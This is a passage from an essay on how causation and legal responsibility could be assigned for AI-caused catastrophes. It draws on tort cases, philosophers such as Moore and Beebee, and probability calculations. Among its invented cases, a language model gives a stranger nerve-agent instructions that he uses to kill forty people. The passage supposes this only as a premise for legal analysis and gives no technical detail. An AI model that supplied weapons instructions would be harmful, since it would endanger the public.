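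Another of Hitchcock's examples is closer to what might happen with AI. A dog bites a right-handed terrorist on the right hand, so the terrorist pushes the button that sets off a bomb with the left hand instead. The bite explains the use of the left hand, and pushing the button with that hand caused the explosion, but the bite did not cause the explosion. Suppose a language model drafts a launch order that an aide would otherwise have drafted. The model affected the order's wording, and the launch depended on the order, but the launch would have happened without the model. As governments use AI for more of their routine work, more wars will involve links like this. Anyone who treats every unbroken chain of dependence as causation would have to attribute those wars to AI.

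Checking the whole chain, as well as each link, removes the draft order from the list of causes. The company's sale stays on the list, because the city would not have been destroyed without it. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) notes that even philosophers who reject the transitivity of causation in general have not questioned it in simple chains of this type.

### Necessary events that did not raise the risk

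An event can also be necessary by coincidence. In the 1890s, a tree fell on a passing streetcar during a violent windstorm in Sugar Notch, Pennsylvania, crushing the roof and injuring the motorman. He had been driving well above the borough's speed limit of eight miles an hour. When he sued the borough for leaving the tree standing, its lawyers argued that his speed had caused the injury because it had brought the car under the tree just as the tree fell.

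The speed passes the but-for test, but in *Berry v. Borough of Sugar Notch* (1899) Justice Fell called the argument that it caused the accident "somewhat sophistical" and upheld the motorman's claim. He wrote that the car's arrival as the tree fell was "the merest chance", since the tree might also have hit a slow car and a fast one might have already passed safely. Fell added that he might have decided differently if the tree had already been lying across the track, because speeding would have made it harder for the driver to stop.

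Judged before the accident, the motorman's speeding did not raise the probability of his injury and may even have lowered it. Suppose that the tree was equally likely to fall at any second during a given hour, and that a car at the legal speed spends six seconds within its reach. The chance of a hit is 6 in 3,600, or 1 in 600. A car going twice as fast spends three seconds there, so the chance is 1 in 1,200. In this example, the speeding halved the risk of the injury, even though the injury would not have happened without it.

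Much of AI's influence on later events will be like the streetcar's speed. If the company had released its model a month later, the contractor might have finished its work on a different date and a more sceptical officer might have been on duty during the false alarm. The release date would then be a but-for cause of the city's destruction, although nobody could have thought one month more dangerous than another. Over decades, such small effects would spread until, without AI, hardly any catastrophe would have happened exactly as it did. A forecaster who counted all these effects as causes would give an AI-caused catastrophe almost the same probability as a catastrophe of any kind.

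Requiring a cause to raise the probability of the outcome would remove these coincidences. It would also suit language models, which can give different answers to the same prompt, so an investigator often cannot be certain what would have happened otherwise. Lewis allowed for chance by saying that one event depends on another if the first would have been much less likely without the second. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry's example, someone turns up a dial that makes a bomb more likely to explode. If the bomb explodes, turning the dial was a cause, even though the bomb might have exploded anyway.

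Probability raising fails as a complete test, though, because it misses causes that pre-empt a back-up. If the second warning system was certain to send its false report, the first did not make a launch more likely, but it still caused the launch. An investigator who used probability raising to shorten the list would have to make an exception for cases with a back-up.

### What failures to act add

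So far the list consists mostly of things that people or machines did. It grows quickly when it also includes things they failed to do. Suppose a standard test would have revealed the fault in the warning system, and the company, the contractor, the ministry, an independent laboratory and an allied government could each have run it, but none did. If any one of them had, the false report would never have reached the officer, so each of the five omissions is a but-for cause.

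A failure to regulate can add hundreds of causes. If a bill to make the test compulsory needs 201 votes in a 400-member parliament and fails by 180 to 220, no single opponent is a but-for cause of the failure, because one changed vote would not have passed the bill. Under the NESS test, however, all 220 opponents are causes. Any 200 votes against were enough to defeat the bill, and 199 were not, so each opponent was a necessary member of some sufficient set. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, any group of 21 opponents is a cause, because 21 changed votes would have passed the bill, and every opponent belongs to at least one such group.

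Philosophers disagree about whether omissions are causes. Moore thinks they are not, because a non-event is nothing and so cannot cause anything. Fumerton replies that causes are facts, and that one person's failure to help someone who is drowning is as much a fact as another person's pushing them in. The missile-warning case somewhat supports Fumerton. The ministry removed a screen, which is an act, but the officer would have been equally blind if the ministry had never bought one. It would be odd if the missing screen were a cause only when the ministry had removed it.

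If omissions can be causes, there has to be some limit on which ones count. The usual example is a gardener who fails to water someone's flowers, which die. The Queen did not water them either, and they would have lived if she had, yet many people say that only the gardener's omission was a cause. One explanation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that an omission can be a cause only if it departs from what is normal or expected. Another is that both omissions were causes, but the Queen's is just irrelevant to most conversations. Fumerton takes a similarly practical view of the law, arguing that too many people's inactions are usually relevant to an outcome for a legal system to pursue them all, and that a general duty to prevent harm would intrude too far on people's freedom.

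The first explanation is awkward for AI, where expectations about testing are still changing. If an omission is a cause only when somebody was supposed to act, a new testing standard could turn the company's failure to test into a cause of the launch, even though the software and its effects would be the same. It seems better to keep the untested model in the graph either way and treat the standard as evidence about who should answer for it, although this makes the list of causes very long.

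### Adding what the agent believed

Beckers combines a causal test with a test of what the agent believed. His account is meant both for judging the actions of AI systems and for use by those systems when they choose what to do, so he keeps its demands on them modest. A system has control over its action, for example, if its program is running correctly. An agent with control is responsible for an outcome if its action caused the outcome, by his version of the NESS test, and it believed that a different action would have done one of two things:

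- made the outcome less likely; or
- left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to be its cause.

Beckers describes a bomb with two switches and wiring that sets it off if either switch is on. A second assassin thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the first will turn on the first switch. Turning on the second switch raises the chance of an explosion from 60 to 100 percent, but because of how the detonators are wired, it also lowers the chance that his choice will be a cause of the explosion from 60 to 40 percent. An AI system designed only to avoid being a cause of harm would turn on the second switch and make the explosion certain. Beckers therefore puts the likelihood of the outcome ahead of the likelihood of being a cause of it.

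The second condition covers people who expect the harm to happen without them. Each member of a ten-person firing squad can say that the prisoner would have died anyway. If only the likelihood of death counted, nobody would be responsible. But each member could have refused to shoot, which would have made them less likely to be a cause of the death without making the death more likely. The same reasoning applies to two contractors who each knew that the other's system would raise the false alarm.

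In the missile-warning case, the condition about beliefs would excuse the inventor of the transistor, who had no idea that the work made this launch more likely. It would excuse fewer people in the AI industry. The condition sets no minimum increase in probability, so a chip designer who believed that each sale made nuclear war more likely by one in a trillion would meet it. Beckers also defines degrees of responsibility, and the designer's could be very small. The warning system might meet the condition too, if it represented a launch as more likely after a report than after silence, but so would any warning system that worked properly. Beckers separates responsibility from blame, which also depends on matters such as whether the outcome was bad and what the agent would have had to sacrifice to act differently.

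A more serious problem is that the formal definition uses the probabilities the agent actually had in mind. A company that studied the risk of false alarms and sold its model anyway would meet the condition, while a rival that never studied it might not. Beckers introduces the idea by saying that the agent "should have been able to foresee" the danger. A standard based on that wording would be fairer to the company that did the research, but somebody would have to decide how much a developer ought to have known.

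## Why a limit on steps or years is arbitrary

After drawing the graph and running the tests, an investigator still has a list of causes that goes back past the transistor. The easiest way to shorten it is to stop after a fixed number of intermediate causes, say five, or a fixed number of years. Either rule could keep the false report and drop the inventor. Michael Moore has given a serious argument for something close to a step limit, and English courts applied a time limit in homicide cases for centuries, though people often dismiss such limits as arbitrary.

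### Moore's case for causation that weakens

In *Causation and Responsibility* (2009), Moore argues that causation is scalar (it comes in degrees) and weakens as it passes along a chain. He proposes that it loses strength "in proportion to the number of events through which it is transmitted" (quoted in Beebee, *Legal Responsibility and Scalar Causation*, 2013). One of his examples is Julius Caesar leading an army across the Rubicon, a river in Italy, in 49 BC to start a civil war. Suppose a modern firm loses business because a former partner reveals its trade secrets. Caesar's crossing passes the but-for test, since the firm would probably never have existed without it. Moore still thinks the crossing contributed too little to count as a cause of the loss, because a huge number of events separate the two, while the partner's breach of contract is much closer.

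On this view, distance in miles or years matters only indirectly. Critics of the idea that remote causes are weak often cite a murderer who posted poisoned sweets from California to a victim across the country, or a bomb that lies buried for years before it injures somebody. Moore's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that distance and time are perhaps a "serviceable proxy" for the number of events in between. Few events occur between posting a parcel and its arrival, even when it travels a long way.

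The proposal is attractive because it would explain why no area of law traces responsibility back indefinitely, and would do so by citing a fact about causation, as Moore thinks justice requires. It would also explain why an accomplice who lures a victim into an alley often seems less of a cause of the death than the shooter, since more events lie between the luring and the death. In the missile-warning case, it ranks the causes sensibly. The false report is a strong cause of the city's destruction, the company's sale is a weaker one, and the invention of the transistor is hardly a cause at all.

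Once the scale exists, the law only has to "draw the line for liability somewhere on the scale", as Moore puts it. A forecaster could do the same by counting a future as an AI-caused catastrophe only if the AI system's contribution was above some level.

### Whether causation comes in degrees

Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, two philosophers of criminal law, challenged scalar causation, the idea that causation comes in degrees, in a review of Moore's book. Alexander had already concluded in *Michael Moore and the Mysteries of Causation in the Law* (2011) that the idea gives counterintuitive results. He doubts that causing harm affects what a criminal deserves, but assumed for the sake of argument that it does.

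In a 2012 reply to the review, Moore defended the view that causation, counterfactual dependence, blame and culpability all come in degrees. A note to the reply adds that another factor can compete with the defendant's act, in degree of causal contribution, only if it is not itself an effect of that act. The leader's order was an effect of the false report, so on Moore's account it cannot reduce the contractor's share by outweighing the contractor's act. Only the number of links between the report and the deaths could reduce that share, so the account depends heavily on how many links are counted.

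Even if Moore is right that causation comes in degrees, a court would still need a way to measure them. As Beebee points out, it is easy to order the events on one chain and say that the sale was further from the deaths than the report was. But judges also have to be consistent between cases. If a court has ruled that speeding was too remote a cause of a streetcar accident, it should be able to say whether a shipyard worker's exposure to asbestos was more or less remote from the cancer that appeared years later. Ordering the events within each case does not answer that, so the court needs a unit of distance that applies to both.

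Beebee also doubts that people believe causation fades in this way. They agree about Caesar, but they readily talk about the present effects of the Industrial Revolution or the British colonisation of Australia. Legal inquiries sometimes go back a long way too. A New Zealand statute of 1975 lets a tribunal investigate Maori claims about government policies as old as the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi. A time limit would be strange if it allowed 170 years for those claims but less than an hour for the streetcar case.

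Another of Beebee's examples is less convincing. In the late 1980s, the United States paid reparations to Japanese Americans whom it had interned during the Second World War. But the internees lost their freedom during the war, and only the payment came forty years later. Moore might also argue that, in the New Zealand claims, the loss of a piece of land is one long condition rather than a chain of thousands of events. Whether that works depends on how one counts events.

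A newer criticism is that talk of degrees of causation adds nothing useful. In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) observe that philosophers generally define these degrees in terms of something else, such as how necessary the cause was, how close it came to being sufficient, or how near it was in time. (Moore leaves open the possibility that the degrees are basic, but Beebee objects that a court could then settle disputes about them only by intuition.) These measures can rank the same causes differently. When lightning starts a forest fire, the oxygen in the air is more necessary than the lightning, because a careless smoker might have started a fire anyway. But the lightning is much closer to being sufficient, because forests always contain oxygen and seldom burn.

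The five philosophers use their own article as another example. If one author had the central idea, another put in most of the hours, and a third wrote most of the words, each of those facts could matter when they decide whom to thank or who should do the revisions. But there is no further fact about who caused the article most. They therefore recommend "cutting out the middleman". A judge who finds that one contractor was more negligent than another, or did more damage, can divide the liability on that basis, without first deciding who caused more of the outcome.

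This seems right, and it has little effect on a forecaster's work. Baron and colleagues discuss causation between particular events, such as one report and one launch. They find it plausible that general types of cause differ in strength, as when people say that smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity is. A forecaster who asks how strongly AI warning systems promote accidental launches is asking about a general type of cause. A court has more difficulty, because it has one destroyed city and has to decide what to measure.

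### The number of steps depends on the description

Moore wants to measure events, and Beebee's most damaging objection is that nobody can count them in the way he needs. There is no definite number of events between two moments until someone specifies what size of event to count. We can count the weddings in a town last year, for example, but each wedding includes an entrance, some readings and an exchange of vows, and the vows consist of separate words.

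A lawsuit over guns shows how much room this leaves for argument. Mexico sued several American gun manufacturers over weapons that had reached its drug cartels, and had to show that violations of gun-sale laws were a proximate cause of its losses. The manufacturers counted eight steps:

1. Manufacturers sell guns to distributors.
2. Distributors sell them to dealers.
3. Dealers sell them to buyers with illegal intentions.
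4. The buyers smuggle the guns into Mexico or sell them to smugglers.
5. The cartels buy the guns.
6. The cartels use them.
7. People and property in Mexico suffer harm.
8. The Mexican government loses money as a result.

In Mexico's much shorter version, the manufacturers had helped traffickers arm the cartels, and the government had to spend money to deal with the violence.

In *Estados Unidos Mexicanos v. Smith & Wesson Brands Inc* (2024), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, reasoned that the count should start at the third step, because the relevant violation was the dealers' illegal sales, which the manufacturers had allegedly aided. It also said that describing a causal chain in many steps does not show that the connection is weak. Its example was a sailor who falls asleep at a ship's helm and leans on it, which moves the tiller, turns the rudder and sends the ship off course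 into a dike, so that a farmer downstream has to build a levee. The sailor's negligence still foreseeably caused the farmer's expense, even though the events can be described in many steps.

When the case went to the Supreme Court, a business group, the American Free Enterprise Chamber of Commerce (2024), warned in its brief about what "each additional step in a causal chain" would allow foreign governments to do. In June 2025 the Court unanimously reversed the First Circuit's decision, ruling for the manufacturers. According to SCOTUSblog's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, it held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers aided and abetted the dealers' illegal sales. This holding does not rest on the number of steps.

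Under a step limit, defendants would have a reason to split events up and claimants a reason to merge them. The contractor in the missile-warning case could say that a satellite recorded a flash, the software combined it with radar data, the model classified it, the model wrote a report, the screen displayed the report, the officer read it, the officer phoned a superior, an aide briefed the leader, the leader gave an order, a crew launched a missile and the warhead exploded. A lawyer for the survivors could say that the system raised a false alarm and the leader acted on it. Both accounts are accurate, but the first has eleven events and the second has two.

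Software makes the problem worse because a computer works in a vast number of separate steps. Suppose each operation depends on the one before it and weakens the chain by a billionth. After ten billion operations, the chain would have less than one ten-thousandth of its original strength. The warning system would then barely count as a cause of the words on its own screen. Moore would no doubt say that a processor's operations are too small to count, but he would need to explain why and say which events are large enough.

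### A measure that does not change with the description

There is a quantity that stays the same however finely anyone describes the chain. Suppose that deploying the contractor's system raises the chance of a false alarm over some period from 0.10 to 0.30, and that a false alarm raises the chance of a launch from 0.05 to 0.45. (These figures are far too high to be realistic, but they keep the arithmetic simple.)

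With the system in place, the chance of a launch is 0.17, which is 0.30 × 0.45 for the cases with a false alarm plus 0.70 × 0.05 for the cases without one. Without the system, it is 0.10 × 0.45 plus 0.90 × 0.05, or 0.09. Deployment raises the chance of a launch by 0.08. A quicker way to get 0.08 is to multiply the 0.20 that deployment adds to the chance of a false alarm by the 0.40 that a false alarm adds to the chance of a launch.

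The description can also include the officer, who sends the leader a report with probability 0.9 if there is an alarm and 0.1 if there is not. The leader orders a launch with probability 0.5 after a report and never without one. These figures agree with the earlier ones, since 0.9 × 0.5 is 0.45 and 0.1 × 0.5 is 0.05. Nothing in the world has changed, but the chain now has three links, with differences of 0.20, 0.80 and 0.50, and their product is still 0.08.

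Compare this with a simple version of Moore's idea, in which causation loses half its strength at every link.

| Description of the chain | Links | Increase in the chance of a launch | Strength under the halving rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment, launch | 1 | 0.08 | 1/2 |
| Deployment, alarm, launch | 2 | 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08 | 1/4 |
| Deployment, alarm, report, launch | 3 | 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.08 | 1/8 |

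If a court required a strength of at least one fifth, deployment would count as a cause of the launch only until somebody mentioned the officer. If each link reduced the strength by less than half, it would just take more links to fall below the threshold. As long as each link removes a fixed fraction of the strength, a lawyer can get below any threshold by adding enough true details to the chain.

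Algebra shows why the multiplication works. Let *a* be the chance of an alarm with the system and *b* the chance without it. Let *c* be the chance of a launch after an alarm and *d* the chance without one. The chance of a launch with the system is *ac* + (1 − *a*)*d*, which equals *d* + *a*(*c* − *d*). Without the system it is *d* + *b*(*c* − *d*). Subtracting the second from the first gives (*a* − *b*)(*c* − *d*), the product of the two differences. The same reasoning applies to each further link.

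The shortcut works only if each event either happens or does not, and the events form a single chain with no side routes. The probabilities must also describe what deployment itself would change. If an international crisis led the ministry both to deploy the system and to prepare for war, comparing launches with and without the system would mix the effects of deployment with those of the war preparations.

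A side route would exist if the leader trusted the new system more than the old one. Suppose the chance of a launch after an alarm is 0.45 with the new system but only 0.25 with the old one. Deployment then raises the chance of a launch from 0.07 to 0.17, an increase of 0.10. Multiplying deployment's effect on the chance of an alarm by an alarm's effect on the chance of a launch gives 0.08 with the new system's figures and 0.04 with the old system's. Both answers are wrong because deployment now affects the launch in two ways, through the number of alarms and through the leader's trust.

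An investigator can just as easily go wrong by treating an event as binary when it is not. Suppose both systems raise alarms with probability 0.30, but the old system's alarms are hesitant and the new system's are confident. If a launch follows a hesitant alarm with probability 0.10 and a confident one with probability 0.60, deploying the new system raises the chance of a launch by 0.30 × 0.50, or 0.15. An investigator who recorded only whether there was an alarm would find no difference at the first link and conclude that deployment was harmless. In cases like these, the investigator should skip the shortcut and compare the chance of a launch with the new system to the chance without it. That comparison does not use the links, so it cannot depend on how many there are.

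This also helps explain why Moore's view is attractive. Long chains often connect events only weakly, because many of their links are weak. Ten links with a difference of 0.5 each give a product of about 0.001. But ten links with a difference of 0.99 each give about 0.90, which is why the sleeping sailor does not seem remote from the farmer's levee. Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon does seem remote from this particular firm's loss, because nobody can show that it made the loss more likely. The Industrial Revolution clearly made much of modern life more likely, despite the many events in between.

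Moore applies his theory to cases like the speeding streetcar at Sugar Notch, where he thinks too many events separated the speeding from the fallen tree. The number of events seems irrelevant. If the tree had stood fifty metres from where the driver began to speed, far fewer events would have separated the two, but its fall would have been just as coincidental.

Using the increase in probability removes the dependence on description, but we still need a threshold to decide where to stop. Deployment raised the probability from 0.09 to 0.17, an increase of 0.08, so it is included if the threshold is 0.05 but not if it is 0.10. It would also be left out if we required a cause to at least double the probability, since 0.17 is slightly less than twice 0.09. The measure also still misses causes that pre-empt a back-up.

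### Time limits and the year-and-a-day rule

A limit in years avoids the worst problem with a limit in steps, since describing a year in more detail doesn't make it longer. The best-known example in the law of homicide is the year-and-a-day rule. The UK Parliament's *Law Reform (Year and a Day Rule) Act 1996* describes it as the rule under which an act was "conclusively presumed not to have caused a person's death" if the person died more than a year and a day later. No evidence could overturn this presumption, so if a stabbing victim died just one day past the limit, the attacker could not be guilty of murder, even if every doctor agreed that the wound was fatal.

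The rule probably developed because it was hard to prove what had caused a death, as a paper from Jersey's parliament, the States Assembly, suggests. The paper traces the rule to the Statute of Gloucester of 1278. If a man died two years after being stabbed, a medieval jury had no good way to tell whether the wound or a fever had killed him. The jury could reasonably assume that the longer he had survived, the less likely it was that the wound had killed him.

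By the late twentieth century, medicine had undermined this reasoning. Doctors could often trace a death to an old injury, and hospitals could keep a dying patient alive for a long time. The Law Reform Commission of Hong Kong's *The Year and a Day Rule in Homicide* (1997) gives the example of a victim who spends 13 months on life support before dying. Under the rule, the attacker would have escaped a murder charge because medical care had delayed the death. England abolished the rule in 1996, and Hong Kong followed in 2000.

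Parliament did keep a softer time limit. Under the same Act, a prosecution needs the consent of the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, if the injury happened more than three years before the death. Three years is no less arbitrary than a year and a day. But after three years a senior official only has to review the case, so a badly chosen limit does much less damage.

A time limit for AI catastrophes also requires a choice of starting date. Suppose the company finished training its model in 2026 and sold it to the contractor in 2028, and the false alarm came in 2032. Under a five-year limit, the company is a possible cause if the years are counted from the sale, but not if they are counted from the end of training. If the fault lay in the training, the end of training is at least as natural a starting date as the sale.

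The delay may also be unrelated to the strength of the connection. Suppose the fault appears only when sunlight reflects off clouds in a rare pattern, and this does not happen for six years. Like the buried bomb, the software was as dangerous in the sixth year as in the first, and the wait did not make the company any less of a cause.

Michael Moore rejects the idea that courts need to choose a period of time to examine. The legal scholar Mark Kelman had accused them of choosing one arbitrarily. In one of Kelman's examples, an epileptic driver had a seizure and ran over several children. The driver argued that he had not acted voluntarily, but the court looked back to his decision to drive. In another, police officers took a drunk man out of his home and arrested him for being drunk in public, and the court did not look back to his decision to drink. Katz (1994), in *Proximate Cause in Michael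 Moore's Act and Crime*, quotes Moore's answer that a court should search all of time, from the big bang to the heat death of the universe, for a voluntary act that the defendant did with the required state of mind and that proximately caused the harm.

That is a good answer to Kelman, because a court does not have to pick a starting date before it looks at the evidence. But it leaves only the word "proximately" to exclude distant causes. Moore defines that word partly by his scale of weakening causation, so the problem of counting events returns.

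### Whether a rough line can be justified

The usual complaint about a limit of five steps, that nobody can explain why it should not be four or six, is weak on its own. There is no exact age at which people become old, but some people are old. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, any precise break in a smooth scale is arbitrary, so those who think causation is a matter of degree can accept a vague line. A legislature can also pick a precise line for convenience. Most countries let people vote at 18, and although 17 or 19 would have worked nearly as well, there are good reasons not to let five-year-olds vote.

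There can be good reason to draw a line even if its exact place is arbitrary. A threshold for increases in probability is one example. It would be hard to defend 0.05 against 0.06, but a court has good reason to ignore an increase of one in a trillion, and that reason gets steadily weaker as the increase gets larger. The year-and-a-day rule was another example in the Middle Ages, but by 1996 most of the reason for it had gone.

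A step limit has a different defect, which is that there is no fixed number of steps to count. Two people who carefully count the steps between the false alarm and the destruction of the city can get two and eleven, whereas two people who carefully count the hairs on a man's head will get the same number, even if they disagree about whether he is bald. Moving the limit from five steps to six, or making it vague, does not help, because the number of steps does not measure anything.

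Some limits are justified simply because people need to finish what they are doing. Judge William Andrews defended the law's limits on these practical grounds in his 1928 dissent in *Palsgraf*, and a similar excuse applies to a forecasting question that counts only deaths within a year. This is fine if the rule is open about it. Parliament could have kept a time limit on murder charges. The old year-and-a-day rule was peculiar because it required courts to presume something about causation that everyone in the room might know to be false.

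Defenders of a step limit still have one good option, which is to define a step. The first-house rule in the railway cases counted houses, and everyone could apply it because everyone could agree on what a house was. A law on AI catastrophes might similarly count organisations, and hold responsible only the organisation that used the system and the two before it in the supply chain. In the missile-warning case, that would cover the ministry, the contractor and the company, but not the chip firm.

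Such a rule would be clear but easy to evade. The company could sell its model through a subsidiary, which would put the company one step further back and outside the limit, although the model, the false alarm and the danger to the city would be the same. To prevent this, judges would have to ignore intermediaries that make no real difference, and they would need some other test to identify them. Counting human decisions is more promising, because people, unlike radar signals and processors, can answer for what they decide. But the reason for stopping would then be what people chose to do, and the number of choices would matter much less than who made them and what they knew.

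## Stopping at a later human choice or an unforeseeable harm

Courts have rules for when to stop tracing causes at a particular kind of event, wherever it falls in the chain. One is a later person's deliberate wrong. Another is a harm that the earlier actor could not have foreseen, or that was unrelated to what made the earlier act careless. Under any of these rules, someone whose act passes the but-for test can still escape liability.

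A second invented case helps to separate them. Suppose a man asks the company's model how to make a nerve agent, and the model gives him instructions he could not have found elsewhere. He makes the agent and releases it in a railway station, killing forty people. The company's decision to release the model was a but-for cause of these deaths, just as its decision to sell to the contractor was a but-for cause of the city's destruction. But the man knew what he was doing, whereas the officer and the leader in the missile-warning case believed a false report.

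### Free and informed acts

An intervening cause is a later act or event that helps to produce the harm. Lawyers call it a superseding cause if it also relieves the earlier actor of responsibility. Hart and Honoré gave the best-known account of which human acts do this. In a passage that Abrams quotes, they hold that a "free, deliberate and informed act or omission of a human being" breaks the connection between the earlier act and the harm if the person meant to exploit the situation the earlier actor had created.

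Hart and Honoré single out deliberate acts and abnormal events as causes. On their view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, these kinds of event can both begin a causal chain and end it.

A Kentucky court made this distinction in *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co.* (1910). A railway's tank car had derailed and spilled gasoline into the streets. Three hours later a man named Duerr dropped or threw a match, and the explosion threw the plaintiff out of bed and wrecked his house. Duerr said he was lighting a cigar. Witnesses said that he had no cigar, that the railway had dismissed him that morning, and that he had suggested to his friends that they set the gasoline on fire. The court held that the railway would have to pay if Duerr had been careless, but not if he had acted out of malice.

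The man with the nerve agent is like a malicious Duerr, so under Hart and Honoré's rule the tracing stops at him and does not reach the company. The leader's order to launch was also deliberate, but it was not informed, because the leader wrongly thought an attack was under way. Similarly, a waiter who unknowingly serves a poisoned drink chooses to carry it to the table, and nobody thinks that choice absolves the poisoner.

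Duress is a second exception. If a careless driver hits a carriage and a passenger leaps out to save herself, the driver is responsible for her injuries, even if she would have been unhurt in her seat. The leader believed that missiles were minutes away, and so could make a similar plea of duress. The earlier party also remains responsible when the person who acts later is very young, insane or very drunk, and usually when the later act is merely careless. The leader was probably careless in refusing to wait ten minutes for the second radar station, but that would not be enough to release the contractor.

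If the leader instead knew the alarm was false and used it as an excuse for war, the order would be free, deliberate and informed. The deaths would then no longer be attributed to the contractor, although the software, the order and the deaths would be the same.

The last exception, a duty to guard against the later act, matters most for AI companies. Someone who borrows a car and leaves the key in the ignition on a city street is careless because a thief might take it. If the thief's free choice excused the borrower, the duty to remove the key would be worthless. The second *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, contains a similar exception. It says that a later crime does not release an earlier actor who should have realised that someone was likely to take the opportunity to commit it. So the company's position in the nerve-agent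 case depends on whether it had a duty to keep its model from giving such instructions to strangers. A legislature or a court would have to decide that, because Hart and Honoré's rule does not answer that question.

### Whether chains really break

Michael Moore argues that these rules don't describe anything in nature. They seem to rest on the assumption that rare events have no explanation and human choices have no causes, which he calls "stone age metaphysics". The leader's order had causes like anything else, including the report, the leader's training and perhaps fatigue. And a match lights gasoline in the same way whatever the person who drops it intends.

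A defender of the rule could argue that people have libertarian free will, which would make a free choice a new beginning, but in a 2020 survey that Abrams cites, only 18.8 percent of philosophers held this view, while 59.2 percent thought that a choice can be both caused and free. Abrams adds that libertarian free will would not justify the rule anyway, because the waiter with the poisoned cup acts as freely as the poisoner.

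Moore seems right that a malicious act does not interrupt any physical process. It does not follow that courts should ignore it. They may have good reason to stop at the man with the nerve agent because he is to blame, as long as they do not pretend to have found a gap between the model's instructions and the deaths. (Knobe and Shapiro (2021), in *Proximate Cause Explained*, use experiments on ordinary causal judgement to look for a position between these two.)

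In *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility* (2003), Richard Wright, who developed the NESS test, offers a version of the rule that needs no theory of the will. Under his version, a later event supersedes an earlier wrong only if the injury would not have happened without that event and the event was highly unexpected. Malice is often highly unexpected, but ordinary carelessness hardly ever is, because people are careless all the time. Wright criticises the *Watson* court for leaving out the first condition. If somebody else would soon have lit the gasoline by accident, Duerr's malice was no reason to excuse the railway.

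It is less clear how to measure surprise. In *Lynch v. Fisher* (1947), a driver left a truck on a dark road without lights. A car ran into it and caught fire with a couple inside. A bystander pulled them out, then went back for a floor mat to put under the wife's head. He found a pistol in the car and handed it to the husband, who was delirious from the crash and shot the bystander. The Louisiana court accepted that no truck driver could have foreseen this, but it held the defendants liable because no single event was extraordinary given what had gone before.

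Wright thinks this step-by-step method suits people who are trying to reduce a danger, like the bystander. For people who exploit a danger, he would instead ask what the earlier actor could have expected at the time. By this standard, the officer's decision to pass on the false report does not relieve the contractor of responsibility. The leader's order is harder to classify, since a launch in reply does not stop missiles already in flight. The nerve-agent attack is plainly exploitation, so the company's responsibility depends on how likely such an attack seemed when it released the model.

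The step-by-step method also shares a weakness with the limit on steps, because its result depends on how finely the events are divided. A sequence with a chance of 1 in 1,000 looks extraordinary as a whole, but if it is divided into ten steps, each with a chance of about one half, no single step is surprising. Adding detail to the story therefore helps claimants, whereas under a limit on steps it helps defendants.

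### From *Polemis* to the *Third Restatement*

The other group of rules concerns the harm itself. In *Polemis* (1921), someone carelessly dropped a plank on a ship. The plank struck a spark, which lit petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. Nobody could have expected a falling plank to do that, but the English Court of Appeal still held the defendants liable because the fire followed directly from the careless act, with no independent cause in between.

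Seven years later, New York's highest court took a different view in *Palsgraf*. Two guards helped a man onto a moving train and knocked a small parcel out of his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and the shock threw down some scales many feet away, injuring a woman who was waiting for another train. The court ruled against her by four votes to three. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that a careless act wrongs only the people it could be expected to endanger. Even if the guards had wronged the man with the parcel, they had not wronged the woman, because nobody would have thought that someone at the other end of the platform was in danger.

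Andrews, dissenting, thought that the guards owed care to everyone and that the issue was where to stop tracing the consequences. He wrote that the law "arbitrarily declines to trace a series of events beyond a certain point" and called this "practical politics". "Arbitrarily" seems the wrong word, since in the same sentence he gives convenience, public policy and a rough sense of justice as reasons for stopping. But he had no formula that a judge could use to work out in advance where those reasons would set the limit.

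English law moved towards Cardozo's position in *The Wagon Mound* (1961). The charterers of a ship carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and it drifted under a timber wharf where men were welding. Their supervisor stopped the work, asked whether the oil could burn on water, was told it could not, and let them resume. The next day, molten metal probably fell on floating cotton waste and ignited the oil. The fire damaged the wharf and a ship. The trial judge found that the charterers could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water, though they could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf's slipways, which it also did. The Privy Council, which heard appeals from Commonwealth countries, rejected *Polemis* and held that the charterers were not liable for the fire.

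The rule that emerged from these cases holds people responsible only for harm within the risk, meaning the kinds of harm that made their conduct wrongful. The American Law Institute's *Third Restatement* (2010) adopts it in section 29. In a standard example, dropping a can of nitroglycerin is careless because it might explode. If the can instead cuts somebody's toe and the person bleeds to death, the death falls outside the risk. The *Third Restatement* applies the same test to most questions about intervening acts. It calls the topic "scope of liability" and keeps the older term "proximate cause" only in brackets, which the Institute hopes to drop in the next edition.

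Moore explains why harm within the risk is a better test than foreseeability alone. Suppose the contractor was careless because it should have foreseen false alarms, and a false alarm then destroys a city. The court has already decided that the contractor could have foreseen a false alarm, so asking again adds nothing. A second question is useful only when the harm that happened differs from the harm that made the conduct careless, and the court then needs to know how closely the two match.

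In the missile-warning case, the launch is within the risk, because the main reason to test a warning system is that a false alarm might lead to a launch. If the system had instead overheated and burned down the command post, the contractor's failure to test for false alarms would not make it responsible for the fire. The nerve-agent deaths are also within the risk, if the company was careless because it released a model that would help people make such weapons. The man's malice does not change this, because malicious users were the reason for care. On this point the rule gives nearly the opposite answer to Hart and Honoré's basic rule, but the same answer as their exception for a duty to guard.

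### Objections to harm within the risk

The usual justification for this limit is a maxim from Warren Seavey, a law professor who advised on the first *Restatement*, that the reasons for creating liability should also limit it. Grady (2013), in *Causation and Foreseeability*, points out that this makes little sense to an economist. If the purpose of liability is to discourage carelessness, making the railway pay for every result of its guards' carelessness would discourage it more. Grady suggests that the reason for a limit must instead be the damage that liability itself can do.

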